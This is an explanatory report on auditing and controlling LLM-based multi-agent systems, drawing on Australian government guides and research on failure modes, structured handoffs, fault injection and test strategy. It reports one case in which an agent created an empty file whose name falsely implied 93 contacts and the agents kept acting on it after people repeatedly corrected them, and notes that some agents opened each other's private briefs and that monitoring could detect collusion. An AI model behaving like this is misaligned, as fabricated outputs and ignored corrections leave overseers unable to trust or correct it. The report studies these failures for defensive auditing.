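The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published one of the earlier guides with government support. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers systems whose agents all operate under one organisation's control. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the failures the guide describes: one unreliable agent derailing a whole process, communication breakdowns, shared blind spots, groupthink and poor coordination. According to IT Brief Australia, the guide recommends simulations to observe how agents interact over time and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also discusses the limits of measuring AI systems.

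*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, August 2026), the institute's next study for the government, extends the analysis to agents from several organisations that share rules, and to open environments with no central authority. It starts from the premise that a system of individually reliable agents may still be unreliable. In one example, an agent hallucinated a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The rest of the group took the file as proof that the list had existed, and tried to recover it even after people told them repeatedly that it never had.

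For a system under one organisation's control, the study suggests four measures, and the experimental evidence for them differs:

- Structured handoffs, in which a message must follow a fixed format, should catch missing items such as an absent test result. They won't catch a plausible wrong value in the right field.
- Using different models should reduce shared blind spots, but in Kim and colleagues' tests mixed teams scored only about 2 percentage points higher on average.
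- An agent that keeps the others on task may help, but its own misunderstanding can reach every brief.
- Checkpoints let a system return to an earlier state, which helps only if someone knows which state was still correct.

The structural audit fits this first kind of system best, because one organisation can read every brief and trace. When a pipeline includes another company's agent, the auditor may see only the messages that pass between the companies, so they would have to agree in advance on what to log and share. The study proposes that organisations with a common framework share monitoring data, mainly to detect collusion, but this would also help an auditor trace an ordinary mistake.

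### Changing structures, adaptable agents and cheaper tests

Some pipelines have no fixed structure. Anthropic's research orchestrator, for example, decides for each request how many subagents to start and what each will do. Others, such as the layered pipeline in Liu and colleagues' example, keep the same topology over thousands of runs. One map of that topology is enough, but the dependencies may still change because the planner may divide each job differently. When dependencies vary between runs, the auditor can check the rules that apply to every run, such as what a brief must contain, and list the dependencies for a sample of traces.

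Agents also depart from the structure their developers planned. Destefanis and Aste's agents sometimes opened each other's private briefs, and Zhou and colleagues' agents sometimes recovered lost information by rereading a website. In both cases, a map of the planned paths would overstate the risk, which is one reason to inject faults before paying for a second path. But an agent that happens to find the right file in one run may not look for it in the next, or after a change of model.

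The most serious challenge to a structural audit is that testing each agent separately may find more faults per hour. Barke and colleagues' labels support this. In each of their three sets of runs that came mostly or entirely from multi-agent systems, about a third of the decisive failures came from misreading a tool's output. An agent can make this mistake on its own, and a developer can test for it with little effort. If a test of one agent takes 6 minutes and finds a fault 10% of the time, it finds one fault per hour on average. A joint test that takes 30 minutes would have to find a fault half the time to match that rate.

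Testing agents separately can't find every kind of fault, though. About half of the interface failures in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment came from changes that merged cleanly and then broke, and each of those changes can pass its own tests. It makes sense to test the individual agents first, then their dependencies and handoffs once those tests stop finding much.

This evidence doesn't show whether following the structural map works better than spreading checks evenly. The attribution benchmarks start from runs that have already failed, and in the fault-injection studies, researchers choose where the faults go. Liu and colleagues tested whether knowing the topology helps a judge label failures, but not whether it helps an auditor decide where to look. A direct comparison would give two groups of auditors the same pipelines and the same amount of time. One group would follow the map,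 the other would spread its checks evenly, and researchers would compare the confirmed faults each group found and how much harm those faults could do.

The result would depend on how unevenly faults are distributed. Suppose a quarter of the places in a pipeline are uncovered dependencies or single paths, with a fault in 20% of runs, and the rest have a fault in 4%. A check guided by the map would find a fault 20% of the time, and a random check 8% of the time. If the rate is 8% everywhere, the map doesn't help, and the hours spent drawing it are wasted. Companies can start to measure this by keeping some checks random and comparing their results with those of the guided checks over many audits, counting only faults that the auditors did not inject.
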